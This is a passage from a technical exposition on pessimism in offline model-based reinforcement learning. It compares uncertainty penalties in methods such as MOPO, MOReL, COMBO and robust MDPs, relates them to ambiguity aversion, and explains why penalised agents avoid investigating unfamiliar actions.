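According to Yu and colleagues, one advantage of a gradual penalty is that an agent can take a few risky steps and then return to familiar territory, whereas HALT ends the rollout at the first unknown state-action pair. Suppose a shortcut starts with a step of uncertainty 0.3 and then offers ten familiar steps with a reward of 2 each, while the ordinary route offers ten steps with a reward of 1 each. With $\lambda$ at 5, MOPO subtracts 1.5 for the uncertain step, but the shortcut's familiar steps earn 10 more than the ordinary route, ignoring discounting. With a cut-off of 0.2, HALT would end the rollout before the agent reached those steps.

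If the model is wrong about the uncertain step, the robot may not arrive where the ten good steps begin. The theoretical $\lambda$ accounts for this risk because it is as large as the maximum discounted reward from all future steps. If the model is completely wrong about a step, so that $u$ is 1, MOPO's theoretical penalty is $\gamma r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, the same as the discounted penalty for entering HALT when $\kappa$ is $r_{\max}$. However, MOPO's rollout continues, so later rewards may offset the penalty. A smaller, hand-tuned $\lambda$ gives up this protection to let the agent take more uncertain steps.

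### Two tasks that reward leaving the data

Yu and colleagues designed MOPO so that an agent may leave the data support when the expected gain outweighs the penalty. In 2020 they tested this on two simulated tasks, using data from agents pursuing a different goal and recalculating the reward for each recorded step. In the first task, the data came from a half-cheetah learning to run, and the new reward also counted height, so the half-cheetah had to jump while running. In the second, the data came from a four-legged "ant" learning to run straight ahead, and the new reward was for running at a 30-degree angle.

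| Average return | Jumping half-cheetah | Ant at 30 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Best run in the record | 1,809 | 2,312 |
| MOPO | 4,017 | 2,531 |
| MOPO with ensemble disagreement as the penalty | 3,577 | 2,256 |
| MOPO without the penalty | −981 | 19 |
| Best policy-constraint method | 1,070 | 2,333 |

MOPO's return was more than twice that of the best recorded run on the jumping task and about 9 per cent higher on the ant task. A policy can beat every recorded run by combining good parts of several, so a higher return doesn't prove that the agent reached states outside the data. Yu and colleagues also show images of the learned behaviour, which they say reaches such states.

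The penalty seems to have helped the agents leave the data successfully, though the evidence that it was necessary is clearer for the ant than for the jumping task. Without the penalty, the ant earned almost nothing, presumably because its policy exploited errors in the model. On the jumping task, results without a penalty varied greatly between training runs, and a closely related algorithm without a penalty averaged 2,971.

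MOPO did worse at larger angles. When the reward required a 45-degree angle, the ant's return was 2,571, below the best recorded run's 3,169. At 60 degrees its return was no better than the average recorded run's, and at 90 degrees it was negative. Yu and colleagues conclude that the method fails when a task depends on states completely outside the data.

### Lowering values without estimating uncertainty

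Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *COMBO*, keep the learned model but drop the uncertainty estimate. COMBO applies conservative Q-learning's two pushes to rollouts. It pushes down the values of the state-action pairs that the current policy visits in the model, and pushes up the values of recorded pairs. The Q-function trains on a mixture, with a fraction $f$ of recorded steps and the rest simulated. For a table of values, the update is

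$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a)=y(s,a)-\alpha\,\frac{\rho(s,a)-d(s,a)}{f\,d(s,a)+(1-f)\,\rho(s,a)}$$

where $y$ is the backed-up value, $\alpha$ is the strength of the pushes, $\rho$ is the pair's share of the simulated steps and $d$ is its share of the record. This version assumes that the current policy produces all the rollouts.

If $f$ is one half, a pair that appears only in rollouts loses $2\alpha$, one that appears only in the record gains $2\alpha$, and one that is equally common in both keeps its value. The deduction for the corridor's side door stops at $2\alpha$ because COMBO's simulated steps provide the counterweight that conservative Q-learning lacked. If the model predicted a better charger behind the door, with a backed-up value of 2, an $\alpha$ of 1 would reduce the door's value to 0 and the robot would ignore it. With an $\alpha$ of 0.4, the value would be 1.2 and the robot would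 open the door.

COMBO makes the same deduction for every unrecorded pair, whether the model predicts its outcome well or badly. It therefore can't favour waiting in cell 2 over opening the door on the grounds that waiting is easier to predict. It relies on the model's predicted outcomes and on how often each pair appears.

COMBO's lower bound is weaker than conservative Q-learning's. If $\alpha$ is large enough, a policy's average learned value over the *starting* states is no higher than the true average, but the learned values of individual states can be too high. However, COMBO is often less conservative on recorded states, since it mainly lowers the values of simulated ones.

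Yu and colleagues avoided uncertainty estimates for two reasons. The theory behind MOPO and MOReL assumes a reliable upper bound on the model's error, but the algorithms use rough substitutes that can fail with deep networks and complex data. The team also found that MOPO's estimate, the largest predicted standard deviation, predicted the model's actual error poorly on the jumping half-cheetah and angled ant tasks. They did not test the ensemble disagreement that MOReL uses.

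COMBO scored 5,309 on the jumping task, compared with 4,017 for MOPO and 3,229 for MOReL. A third task used data from a robot arm trained to open a door, but rewarded closing it. COMBO's success rate was 98 per cent, compared with 66 per cent for MOPO and 43 per cent for MOReL. On the ant task, all three methods scored within about 10 per cent of each other.

Poor uncertainty estimates probably don't explain the whole gap on the jumping task. In the MOPO experiments, Yu and colleagues also tested a version that used the model's true error, taken from the simulator, as the penalty. It scored 3,819, slightly less than ordinary MOPO and far less than COMBO, so even a perfect estimate apparently would not have closed the gap, at least at the penalty strength they used.

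### Penalties on real robots

Ensemble disagreement remains a common measure of uncertainty and is now used to train controllers for physical robots. Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Offline Robotic World Model*, trained a recurrent network to predict a robot's next observation from its last 32 observations and actions. Five output heads make separate predictions, and the penalty is $\lambda$ times the variance between their mean predictions. Unlike MOPO's original measure, this penalty is meant to exclude randomness in the environment. The policy is then trained on long rollouts in the model, with about 100 simulated steps per training round in each of 4,096 parallel copies.

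They first checked the uncertainty measure on recordings from ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. The model's error and the disagreement between its heads both grew as it predicted further ahead. This is more encouraging than the COMBO result, but it is a different kind of evidence. Error and disagreement both tend to grow with rollout length, so a shared trend doesn't show that disagreement can separate good predictions from bad ones at the same step.

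Li and colleagues then varied $\lambda$ while training ANYmal D to walk at a commanded speed, and tested the policies outside the model. With $\lambda$ at 0.5 or below, the policies earned high rewards in the model, but outside it the robot often collided with things or failed to walk. At 1, it walked well. At 2 or above, it often stood still or made small, ineffective movements. This resembles the last row of the two-route example, where a strong penalty makes every route worth less than waiting. A motionless robot is probably easy for a model to predict, and the data came from a controller that followed speed commands without falling.

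In simulation, the penalised method did best overall across three tasks: reaching with a Franka robot arm, walking with a G1 humanoid and walking with ANYmal D. Its advantage was largest on the walking tasks. Conservative Q-learning was competitive on the arm but much weaker at walking. Versions without a penalty also did reasonably well on the arm when the data were broad enough, but they led to falls and collisions on the walking tasks.

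For the hardware test, an ANYmal D robot collected about an hour of its own walking data, roughly 180,000 steps, inside a virtual safety boundary. Li and colleagues trained a policy on recorded data and ran it on the robot. They describe it as the first walking policy learned entirely from offline data with a model-based method and then used on hardware. They also claim that the method needs no physics simulator, but an appendix qualifies this. The real data lacked signals such as foot contacts, which made training unstable, and adding simulated data produced policies that worked more reliably on the robot.

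In their own comparisons on the project's website, the developers at ETH Zurich report hardware performance comparable to that of strong controllers trained online, and better than that of simulator-trained controllers after adding a modest amount of real data.

### Penalising the disagreement that matters

A general weakness of penalties on predicted states is that the size of a difference between predictions may not match its effect on reward. Two models' predictions might differ widely on the angle of a robot's antenna, which has no effect on reward, and only slightly on the robot's distance from a ledge. The penalty would then be too high for the antenna and too low for the ledge.

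Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, instead measure disagreement in value across an ensemble of models. Each model predicts several possible next states, the Q-function assigns each a value, and the penalty is proportional to the spread of the models' average values. MOBILE, a method from 2023, also penalised errors in value rather than in predicted states.

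This method also truncates rollouts, as MOReL does. The model gives each candidate next state a score, called its *energy*, which is lower for more plausible outcomes. If even the lowest-energy candidate is above a threshold, the rollout stops and the agent counts all later value as zero, which is a milder penalty than MOReL's HALT state gives. Zero is a low estimate when rewards are mostly positive. But if the agent receives a reward of −1 for every step until it finishes the task, it could gain by seeking unfamiliar states, because stopping the rollout avoids the later negative rewards.

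Energy scores also address a problem that ensembles can miss. If a robot always passes a post on one side or the other, an ordinary network trained to minimise its average error may predict that it goes straight through. Several such networks could all make this mistake, and their agreement would make the prediction look reliable. In a small test with abrupt jumps in the environment's behaviour, Fang and colleagues found that an ordinary network blurred the jumps in this way, while an energy-based model reproduced them.

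Their performance bound adds the penalised error in familiar regions to a truncation term, which is $2R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ times the probability that the best policy *ever* enters the truncated region. In MOReL's bound, the corresponding term is smaller the later the policy enters that region.

Fang and colleagues report an average score of 80.8 on a standard set of 12 simulated robot tasks, against 80.0 for MOBILE. This difference is too small to show that the new penalty is better. The paper is a preprint, and its conclusion still has a placeholder where the size of the improvement should be.

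## In what sense is pessimism an aversion to uncertainty?

Model-based methods such as MOPO and MOReL give a low value to steps whose outcomes the learned model can't reliably predict. People often choose in a similar way, and economists studying such choices decades before offline reinforcement learning distinguished *risk*, where the probabilities are known, from *ambiguity*, where they are not. Offline pessimism is in principle an aversion to ambiguity, but many of the penalties engineers use also respond to risk.

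### Known odds and unknown odds

In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball at random, and a correct bet pays $100. Many people would rather bet on red than on black. But if the choice is between "red or yellow" and "black or yellow", many of the same people pick "black or yellow".

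No single estimate of the number of black balls explains both choices. Preferring red to black makes sense if fewer than 30 balls are black, while preferring "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" makes sense if more than 30 are. Both chosen bets have known odds (30 in 90 for red and 60 in 90 for "black or yellow"). This preference for known odds is called *ambiguity aversion*.

Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed a rule in 1989 that produces both choices, called *maxmin expected utility*. The decision-maker considers a set $C$ of probability distributions, judges each option $f$ by its lowest expected utility over the set, and picks the option whose lowest value is highest:

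$$\max_f\ \min_{p\in C}\ \mathbb{E}_p[u(f)]$$

Suppose the set allows any number of black balls from 0 to 60, and utility equals money. The lowest expected winnings are 33 dollars for red, 0 for black, 33 for "red or yellow" and 67 for "black or yellow". The rule therefore picks red in the first choice and "black or yellow" in the second.

Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the rule from axioms about preferences. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, mention two of them, uncertainty aversion and certainty-independence. Uncertainty aversion means that someone who is indifferent between two options likes a mixture of them at least as much as either one. For example, flipping a fair coin to decide whether to bet on black or yellow gives a one-in-three chance of winning, however many balls are black. Certainty-independence means that mixing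 both options with the same sure payment doesn't change their ranking.

Anyone whose preferences satisfy all the axioms must therefore choose by the worst case over the set $C$. But the axioms don't determine how large $C$ is. If it contains only one distribution, the rule reduces to ordinary expected utility, with no aversion to ambiguity.

### The worst environment that fits the record

In offline reinforcement learning, the options are policies, and the unknown probabilities describe how the environment responds to actions. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, compare two objectives. Let $\mathcal{M}$ be the set of environments that fit the record, and let $J(\pi,m)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ in environment $m$. The pessimistic objective is

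$$\max_\pi\ \min_{m\in\mathcal{M}}\ J(\pi,m)$$

and the *ambiguity-neutral* Bayesian objective is

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{m\sim P}\big[J(\pi,m)\big]$$

where $P$ is the posterior, which gives each environment a probability in light of the data. The pessimistic objective is maxmin expected utility with policies as options and return as utility.

Suppose the corridor's side door leads either to the closet, worth 0, or to a better charger, worth 2, and the posterior probability of the better charger is 60 per cent. The Bayesian value of opening the door is 1.2, more than the known charger's 1, so an ambiguity-neutral robot opens it. The pessimistic value is 0, so a pessimistic robot goes to the known charger. It would do so even if the probability of the better charger were 99 per cent, as long as the closet remained in the set. The Bayesian objective can also favour policies that try something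 and adapt to the result.

Both objectives treat known odds alike. If a door gave a reward of 2 half the time and nothing otherwise, and the data had established those odds, opening it would be worth 1 under either objective. This form of pessimism is therefore averse to ambiguity (unknown odds) but neutral towards risk (known odds).

Some algorithms that aren't defined using a set of environments also fit this form. Ni and colleagues prove this for methods that take the highest value only over recorded actions, such as BEAR, and for implicit Q-learning when its expectile approaches the maximum. In the matching set $\mathcal{M}$, recorded actions have the same effects as in the data, while every unrecorded action leads to a state that the agent can never leave and where the reward could be as low as $-r_{\max}$. The worst-case value of that state is therefore $-r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, the same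 as MOReL's HALT state. Planning for this worst case leads to the same choices as these algorithms, though few engineers would believe that every untried action ends in a permanent trap.

### How a worst case becomes a penalty

Suppose a model predicts that a step has a 0.9 chance of reaching a state worth 10 and a 0.1 chance of reaching one worth 0. The expected value is 9. If the model's probabilities may be off by 0.2 in total variation, the worst environment moves 0.2 of the probability from the good state to the bad one. The chances become 0.7 and 0.3, and the expected value falls to 7. The loss of 2 is the possible error, 0.2, times the spread between the outcomes, 10. In general,

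$$\min_{p:\ \mathrm{TV}(p,\hat p)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_p[V]=\mathbb{E}_{\hat p}[V]-\varepsilon\,(V_{\max}-V_{\min})$$

where $\hat p$ is the estimate and $\varepsilon$ the possible error. The equation is exact if the best outcome has a probability of at least $\varepsilon$ to lose. Otherwise the loss is smaller. If the model gave the state worth 10 a chance of only 0.1, the value could fall only from 1 to 0.

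Subtracting this penalty is therefore the same calculation as planning for the worst environment. MOPO's theoretical penalty is larger because it replaces the spread with the highest value any state could have. The spread can be much smaller. If the two states were worth 10 and 9.5, the same error of 0.2 would lower the expected value by only 0.1.

A *robust Markov decision process* applies this reasoning at every step. The designer specifies a set of plausible outcome probabilities for each state and action, and the planner always uses the worst of them. If the set contains the true environment with 95 per cent probability, the worst-case return is a lower bound on the true return with at least that probability.

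The bound can be much too low over several steps. Suppose the robot has to succeed at three steps in a row to reach a state worth 10, and the model gives each step a 0.9 chance. The expected value is about 7.3, ignoring discounting. If each estimate may be off by 0.2, the worst case is 0.7 at every step, and the value falls to about 3.4. This assumes that all three estimates are too high by the full 0.2, which is unlikely if their errors are independent.

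### Letting distant models count for less

A fixed set treats every environment inside it as equally worth guarding against and ignores every environment outside it. *Soft robustness* allows any environment but adds a charge for its distance from the estimate, so that an implausible environment has to be very bad to matter. Ni and colleagues derive a penalty from this idea, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), a measure of how far one distribution is from another:

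$$\min_p\Big(\mathbb{E}_p[V]+\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\hat p)\Big)=-\alpha\log\mathbb{E}_{\hat p}\big[e^{-V/\alpha}\big]\approx\mathbb{E}_{\hat p}[V]-\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{\hat p}(V)}{2\alpha}$$

The approximation is good when $\alpha$ is large. For the step with a 0.9 chance of 10, the result is about 8.95 when $\alpha$ is 100, 8.41 when it is 10, and 2.30 when it is 1. At an $\alpha$ of 10, the worst environment lowers the chance of success from 0.9 to about 0.77 and the expected value to 7.68, and the distance term adds back 0.73. This divergence is infinite for any environment that allows an outcome with zero estimated probability, so the penalty offers no protection against such outcomes.

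The variance in the approximation comes from chance, so the formula would deduct the same amount even if the 0.9 were exactly right. The same formula gives the sure payment that a certain kind of risk-averse person would accept in place of the gamble, even with known odds. Soft robustness is therefore hard to separate from risk aversion.

In practice, engineers usually replace the single estimate with an ensemble of models, whose overall variance reflects both chance and disagreement between the models. Ni and colleagues note that researchers have interpreted such penalties as a response to chance, to a lack of data, or to both. They cite a 2023 method by Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes that deliberately covers both by extending the set of plausible environments to include chance.

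### Three sources of loss and one penalty

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, divide the shortfall of a policy learned offline, relative to the best policy, into three parts. The *spurious correlation* is how much the estimates overvalue the learned policy's steps. The *intrinsic uncertainty* is how much they undervalue the best policy's steps. The *optimisation error* is how much the estimated value of the best policy's actions exceeds that of the learned policy's actions. It is zero or negative if the learned policy always takes the action with the highest estimated value.

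Suppose that in cell 3 the door has an estimated value of 2 and a true value of 0, while stepping right has an estimated value of 0.95 and a true value of 1. The robot opens the door and gets 1 less than it would have by stepping right. This loss is the sum of a spurious correlation of 2, an intrinsic uncertainty of 0.05, and an optimisation error of 0.95 − 2, or −1.05.

Picking the action with the highest estimated value favours overestimated actions, so the overestimate and the choice are correlated. Jin and colleagues' algorithm, *pessimistic value iteration*, removes the part of the loss caused by this correlation. It works backwards from the last step. For each state and action, it estimates the reward plus the value of the next state, subtracts a penalty $\Gamma(s,a)$, and clips the result to the range of possible returns. In each state, it then picks the action with the highest result.

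The penalty has to be at least as large as the estimation error at every state and action at once, with high probability. For a table of values, the penalty is

$$\Gamma(s,a)=\frac{\beta}{\sqrt{N(s,a)+1}}$$

where $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the pair appears in the record and $\beta$ is a scaling factor. Online algorithms often add a bonus of the same form to encourage exploration. Jin and colleagues simply reverse its sign.

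They prove that the learned policy then falls short of the best one by at most twice the penalty, summed along the best policy's path:

$$\text{shortfall}\ \le\ 2\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\Gamma(s_h,a_h)\big]$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps and $\pi^*$ is the best policy. A single decision shows where the factor of two comes from. The best option's raw estimate may be too low by as much as $\Gamma$, and the algorithm subtracts another $\Gamma$, so the lowered estimate is at most $2\Gamma$ below the true value. The algorithm chooses the option with the highest lowered estimate, and that option's true value is at least its lowered estimate, so the chosen option is at most $2\Gamma$ worse than the best one.

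The bound depends only on the penalties along the best policy's path. Suppose the record has 399 steps right from cell 1, 99 from cell 2 and 24 from cell 3. The penalties are $\beta/20$, $\beta/10$ and $\beta/5$, so the shortfall is at most twice their sum, $0.7\beta$, even though the record never includes the door. The learned policy can also do better than the operators, since many pointless recorded steps elsewhere don't weaken the guarantee.

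However, the $\beta$ in the theorem is large because it is proportional to the number of state-action pairs times the number of steps, which is 10 × 3 in the corridor. Even with the unspecified constant set to 1 and the logarithmic factor left out, the bound is 21, and no policy in the corridor can earn more than 1. The theorem is more useful for showing which data matter and how fast the loss shrinks, since four times as much data on the best path roughly halves the bound.

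Jin and colleagues also prove that, for any algorithm, there is an environment and a dataset where the expected shortfall is at least a constant fraction of the same sum, without $\beta$. Any offline learner must therefore lose some performance when data on the best path is poor. According to Steier, later work settled how much data model-based offline learning needs when the values fit in a table.

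### Does worst-case reasoning single out pessimism?

Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, argue that overestimates do more damage than underestimates. A learner that picks the policy with the highest estimated value does well as long as one good policy isn't underestimated much and no policy is overestimated much. The second condition is far harder to meet because it requires good data about every policy, while adding expert demonstrations to the dataset can meet the first.

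They also argue that in typical problems most possible policies are bad, few are good, and the dataset contains little information about most of them. An agent that takes its estimates at face value will probably overestimate some of these poorly covered policies and is likely to pick a bad one.

Buckman and colleagues give their algorithms a weight from 0 (no pessimism) to 1 (full pessimism) and say that the best setting generally lies in between. Their bound doesn't show this, because it never gets worse as the weight rises to 1. But the bound covers the worst case, so a weight below 1 could still do better on ordinary problems.

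Xiao and colleagues studied the simplest offline problem, in which an agent chooses once among several options after seeing some past results for each. They considered rules that score each option by its average result plus $\alpha/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of times the option appears in the data. A negative $\alpha$ makes the rule pessimistic, a positive one makes it optimistic, and zero leaves the averages unchanged. If the size of $\alpha$ is suitably limited, all of these rules have the best possible worst-case loss, up to a logarithmic factor.

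The worst case can be equally bad for a pessimistic and an optimistic rule, because it depends on the option with the least data. Suppose option A has 10,000 results averaging 0.5, and option B has one result of 0.5. The pessimistic rule picks A and loses 0.4 if B is really worth 0.9. The optimistic rule picks B and loses 0.4 if B is really worth 0.1. Comparing worst cases therefore gives no reason to prefer either rule.

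Xiao and colleagues then proved that no single rule can come close to the best possible loss in every environment. With two options, a rule that slightly favours one of them does extremely well when that option is better. No rule can match both the one that favours the first option and the one that favours the second, and the ratio of its loss to theirs grows without limit as the data increase. This result concerns relative performance, because all the losses may be small.

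Which rule does better depends on what the operators tried. The pessimistic rule finds a good option if they tried it often. If they tried only bad options, it picks one of those, while the optimistic rule tries something else. Xiao and colleagues compared the bounds for the two rules when a random half of the options is well documented. With 10 options, the pessimistic bound is lower in more than 99 per cent of cases, but with two options this is guaranteed in only 50 per cent. In their simulations, pessimism also did better more often as the number of options grew.

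They did find a criterion that favours pessimism. It divides the loss in each environment by the difficulty of estimating the best option's value. By this measure the pessimistic rule is nearly optimal, while the other two can be arbitrarily bad. The criterion gives less weight to losses when the data contain little information about the best option, which is when pessimism does badly. Jin and colleagues' lower bound also measures loss relative to how well the data cover the best policy, so the disagreement between the two papers is less about the mathematics than about whether this is the right standard.

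Pessimism therefore needs a reason beyond the worst case. Buckman and colleagues make a good point that most policies are bad, but this is a claim about what is likely, and an ambiguity-neutral agent who believed it would also avoid most unfamiliar policies. Xiao and colleagues' proofs cover single decisions in which every option appears in the data at least once, so they don't settle how often optimism would succeed in longer tasks. One result that Ni and colleagues cite fits the pattern, though. In 2024, Zhai and colleagues made MOPO optimistic and got strong results on data from a simulated robot that moved at random, but worse results on other tasks.

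### Choosing a degree of ambiguity aversion

Some methods let the designer choose an attitude to ambiguity more directly. Guo, Shao and Geng (2022), in *Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism-Modulated Dynamics Belief*, criticise robust decision processes for considering only the worst environment. The maxmin rule ranks two policies equally if both have a return of 3 in that environment, even if one has a return of 3 and the other 9 in every other plausible environment.

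They also object to choosing the set in advance. The worst-case return in a set with 90 per cent confidence is meant to be one that the policy exceeds in 90 per cent of plausible environments. But the policy may also exceed it in many of the excluded environments, in which case the worst case is more pessimistic than the designer intended.

Their method keeps a belief, a probability distribution over possible environments. At each simulated step, it draws $N$ candidate predictions from the belief, ranks them by how well the policy would do afterwards, and uses the $k$-th worst. Guo and colleagues describe this as a game against a second player who picks the candidate. Suppose the belief gives a 75 per cent probability that a step leads to a state worth 10 and 25 per cent that it leads to one worth 0:

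| Candidates drawn | Candidate used | Value of the step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the only one | 7.5 |
| 4 | worst | 3.2 |
| 4 | second worst | 7.4 |
| 4 | best | 9.96 |

With one candidate, the method is ambiguity-neutral. Drawing more candidates and using the worst makes it more ambiguity-averse, while using the best makes it ambiguity-seeking. The strict maxmin value would be 0 as long as the bad outcome remained possible, whatever the probabilities.

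Guo and colleagues prove that the game is equivalent to ordinary planning with a shifted belief. For example, using the worst of four candidates is the same as lowering the believed probability of the good outcome from 75 to 32 per cent. The shift depends on the values of the outcomes, so if all the candidate predictions lead to equally good states, the agent is not penalised for not knowing which is right. They report that the method clearly beat earlier ones on 9 of 18 benchmark datasets and was competitive on the rest, without separate tuning for each task.

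### Where the comparison with people is loose

The penalties in practical algorithms are usually rough estimates with tuned weights. Deng, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *Spurious Correlation Reduction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, set out to apply Jin and colleagues' theory with neural networks. They concluded that the exact penalty is almost impossible to compute for large, complex datasets, so they instead subtract a weight times the standard deviation of several Q-networks' estimates.

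Even this didn't work well by itself, because newly trained networks estimate their uncertainty poorly. Deng and colleagues therefore made the policy imitate the recorded actions early in training and gradually removed this constraint. Early in training, then, the agent keeps to recorded actions because of the constraint, regardless of the estimated uncertainty.

A large penalty weight doesn't necessarily mean a strong aversion to ambiguity. Suppose one ensemble's error estimates are one-fifth of the true errors, and another's are accurate. A weight of 5 on the first gives the same penalties as a weight of 1 on the second, so the two agents behave identically. A tuned weight such as MOPO's combines a correction for poor error estimates with whatever degree of caution suits the task.

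Some penalties also persist when no ambiguity is left. As data accumulate, fewer environments fit them, and an ambiguity-averse agent should approach the best policy in the situations the data cover. Conservative Q-learning's penalty depends on the proportions of actions in the data rather than their counts, so with a fixed weight it doesn't shrink as the dataset grows. Buckman and colleagues similarly argue that methods that penalise any departure from the recorded behaviour may miss the best policy even with unlimited data, and that with a high enough weight they only imitate that behaviour.

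The trained agent also does not need to weigh known odds against unknown ones when it acts. The pessimistic calculation happens during training, and the result is often an ordinary policy that picks an action in each state. A robot that learned to go past the side door because of a penalty would behave exactly like an ambiguity-neutral robot that was certain the door led to the closet.

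## Why does the penalty lead to avoidance and not investigation?

Someone who dislikes unknown odds can decline the bet or find out what the odds are. A person facing Ellsberg's urn might pay to look inside, and the robot in the corridor might open the side door once to see what is there. Agents trained with the usual offline penalties learn only to avoid uncertain options, not to investigate them. This is partly due to their aversion to uncertainty and partly due to how offline training applies the penalty.

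### Nothing the agent does lowers the penalty

The *value of information* is how much better an agent can expect to do by choosing after it sees some result than by choosing before. If $R(a)$ is the return from option $a$ and $o$ is the result, it is

$$\mathbb{E}_o\Big[\max_a\mathbb{E}[R(a)\mid o]\Big]-\max_a\mathbb{E}[R(a)]$$

The value of information, before subtracting any reward the agent gives up to get it, is never negative, because the agent could ignore what it saw. It is zero if no result would change the agent's choice.

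In standard offline training, no result of investigating could change the robot's choice. The record is fixed, so even if the robot opens the door in a thousand rollouts, the record will still contain no door openings. The penalty is also a fixed function of state and action. A penalty such as $\beta/\sqrt{N+1}$ shrinks as the count $N$ grows, but $N$ counts recorded visits, so the thousandth simulated visit is penalized as much as the first. The policy usually has no memory, so even if the robot did find a better charger behind the door, it would behave the same way the next time it stood in cell 3.

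Even in the rollouts, the agent may find nothing consistent to learn about, because MOPO picks a random network from its ensemble at every step. A door that leads to a charger early in a rollout can lead to a closet later in the same rollout.

Trying an action can show which of two models is right only if the models predict different results for it. Ensemble disagreement measures that difference, so a penalty on disagreement is highest for many of the actions that would teach the agent most.

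An agent trained this way can still gather some information. Suppose the operators always checked a gauge whose reading changed from day to day, and the reading is part of the state. If checking led to higher reward in the record, a pessimistic agent can learn to check too. But it has no reason to investigate questions that the record leaves open.

### The same division with the opposite sign

When an agent can keep learning, researchers often reward it for trying unfamiliar states and actions. R-MAX, an online algorithm that Brafman and Tennenholtz published in 2002, divides state-action pairs into known and unknown, as MOReL does. A pair becomes known once the agent has tried it a set number of times. Until then, the agent plans as if the pair led to an imaginary state that gives the highest possible reward forever. In MOReL, the agent instead plans as if unknown pairs led to the HALT state,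 which gives a penalty forever.

In the corridor, with a discount factor of 0.9 and a highest reward of 1, the imaginary state is worth 10. The charger is worth 1, so the robot heads for the door. Suppose five tries make a pair known, and the robot finds the closet every time. The door's value then drops to 0, and the robot goes to the charger from then on. The number of pairs is finite, so these detours eventually end. Under MOReL, with a reward of −1 per step in HALT, the door leads to a state worth −10, so the robot never opens it and the door stays unknown.

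On a fixed record, no trial would ever correct the door's value of 10, and Steier calls optimism counterproductive offline for this reason.

Whether to reward or penalise the unknown therefore depends on whether the agent can still learn from its actions. Offline training assumes that it can't. This is true during training but may not be true after deployment, when the agent can see the results of what it does.

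### A trial that a worst-case reasoner declines

Suppose an agent has 100 pulls on a slot machine with two arms. The agent knows that one arm pays 0.5 per pull on average. The other pays either 0.2 or 0.8 on average, with equal chance. Researchers call this kind of problem a *bandit*.

| Strategy | Unknown arm pays 0.8 | Unknown arm pays 0.2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never try the unknown arm | 50 | 50 | 50 |
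| Always pull the unknown arm | 80 | 20 | 50 |
| Try it ten times, then commit to the better arm | 80 | 47 | 63.5 |

The third strategy's figures assume that ten pulls always reveal the better arm. If each pull gives a reward of either 1 or 0, the agent occasionally picks the worse arm after ten pulls, and the average drops to about 63. An agent without memory can use only the first two strategies or a mixture of them, all of which average 50. The third strategy's gain of 13.5 comes entirely from choosing after seeing the results.

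An agent that follows the maxmin rule compares the worst-case returns, 50 and 47, and never tries the unknown arm. An agent that maximises its average return would try it if the chance of a good arm were above 1 in 11. More pulls wouldn't change the maxmin agent's choice. With a million pulls, the trial still lowers the return by 3 if the unknown arm is bad, even though a good arm would add 300,000.

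Whether the agent investigates depends on its criterion as well as its attitude to uncertainty. *Regret* is how much less the agent earns than it could have if it had known the answer. Never trying the unknown arm risks a regret of 30, while the trial risks a regret of 3, so an agent that minimised its worst-case regret would make the trial.

### An inspection that a worst-case reasoner pays for

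Suppose one of two doors gives a reward of 50 and the other gives a reward of -50. The agent can open a door, walk away with a reward of 0, or give up 1 unit of reward to find out which door is which. Opening a door blindly could lose 50. Inspecting and then opening the right door earns 49, whichever door that is, so an agent that plans for the worst case inspects.

The two examples differ in their worst cases. With the arms, the agent already has a safe option worth 50, and in the worst case it learns only that the arm it tried is no better. With the doors, inspection improves the worst outcome because the agent can then make a good choice whichever door is bad.

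An agent with a fixed penalty behaves differently even if it has a memory. Suppose its two models disagree about which door is worth 50 and which is worth −50, so each door has an average predicted value of 0 and a standard deviation of 50. If the penalty equals the standard deviation, opening a door blindly is worth −50, as it is to the worst-case reasoner. But the penalty is the same after the inspection. Opening the right door then scores 50 − 50 = 0, and inspecting subtracts 1, so the total is −1 and the agent walks away.

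The same thing happens with the arms. Suppose each pull of the unknown arm carries a fixed penalty of 0.4. Trying the arm ten times and then committing now scores 63.5 − 22, or 41.5, because the penalty applies to all 100 pulls if the arm is good. The known arm scores 50, so the agent stays with it. Even if the agent discovered that the unknown arm's reward was 0.8, it would count this as 0.4 and return to the known arm, whose reward is 0.5. If the penalty disappeared after the ten trial pulls, the same strategy would score 59.5, and the agent would try the unknown arm.

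An agent that is averse to uncertainty can therefore still seek information. It can also seek control, meaning action that makes outcomes more certain. If the agent couldn't inspect the doors but could pay 10 to put the prize behind both, a worst-case reasoner would do so, because it would then be sure of 40. A fixed penalty removes the reason to investigate, because the agent can't lower the penalty on a situation by getting to know it. The agent still has some room for control, since it can act to reach situations with a low penalty.

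The earlier result that subtracting a penalty is the same calculation as planning for the worst case holds for a single step. Over several steps, it matters whether the worst case can change. In the doors example, the environment stays the same throughout, so the inspection is informative. In a robust Markov decision process, the worst case doesn't depend on what the agent has seen. Even after an inspection showed the prize behind the left door, the planner would assume that the left door was the bad one. Ni and colleagues point out that the optimal values in this formulation depend only on the current state and action, so memory doesn't help.

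### Policies that adapt during use

Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues (2022) argue in *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive* that training should take into account what the agent will see once it is in use. They model each run as taking place in an environment drawn from the posterior, without telling the agent which one. This makes the problem a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), a decision problem with a hidden part. They call it an *epistemic* POMDP because the hidden part is only what the offline data left uncertain.

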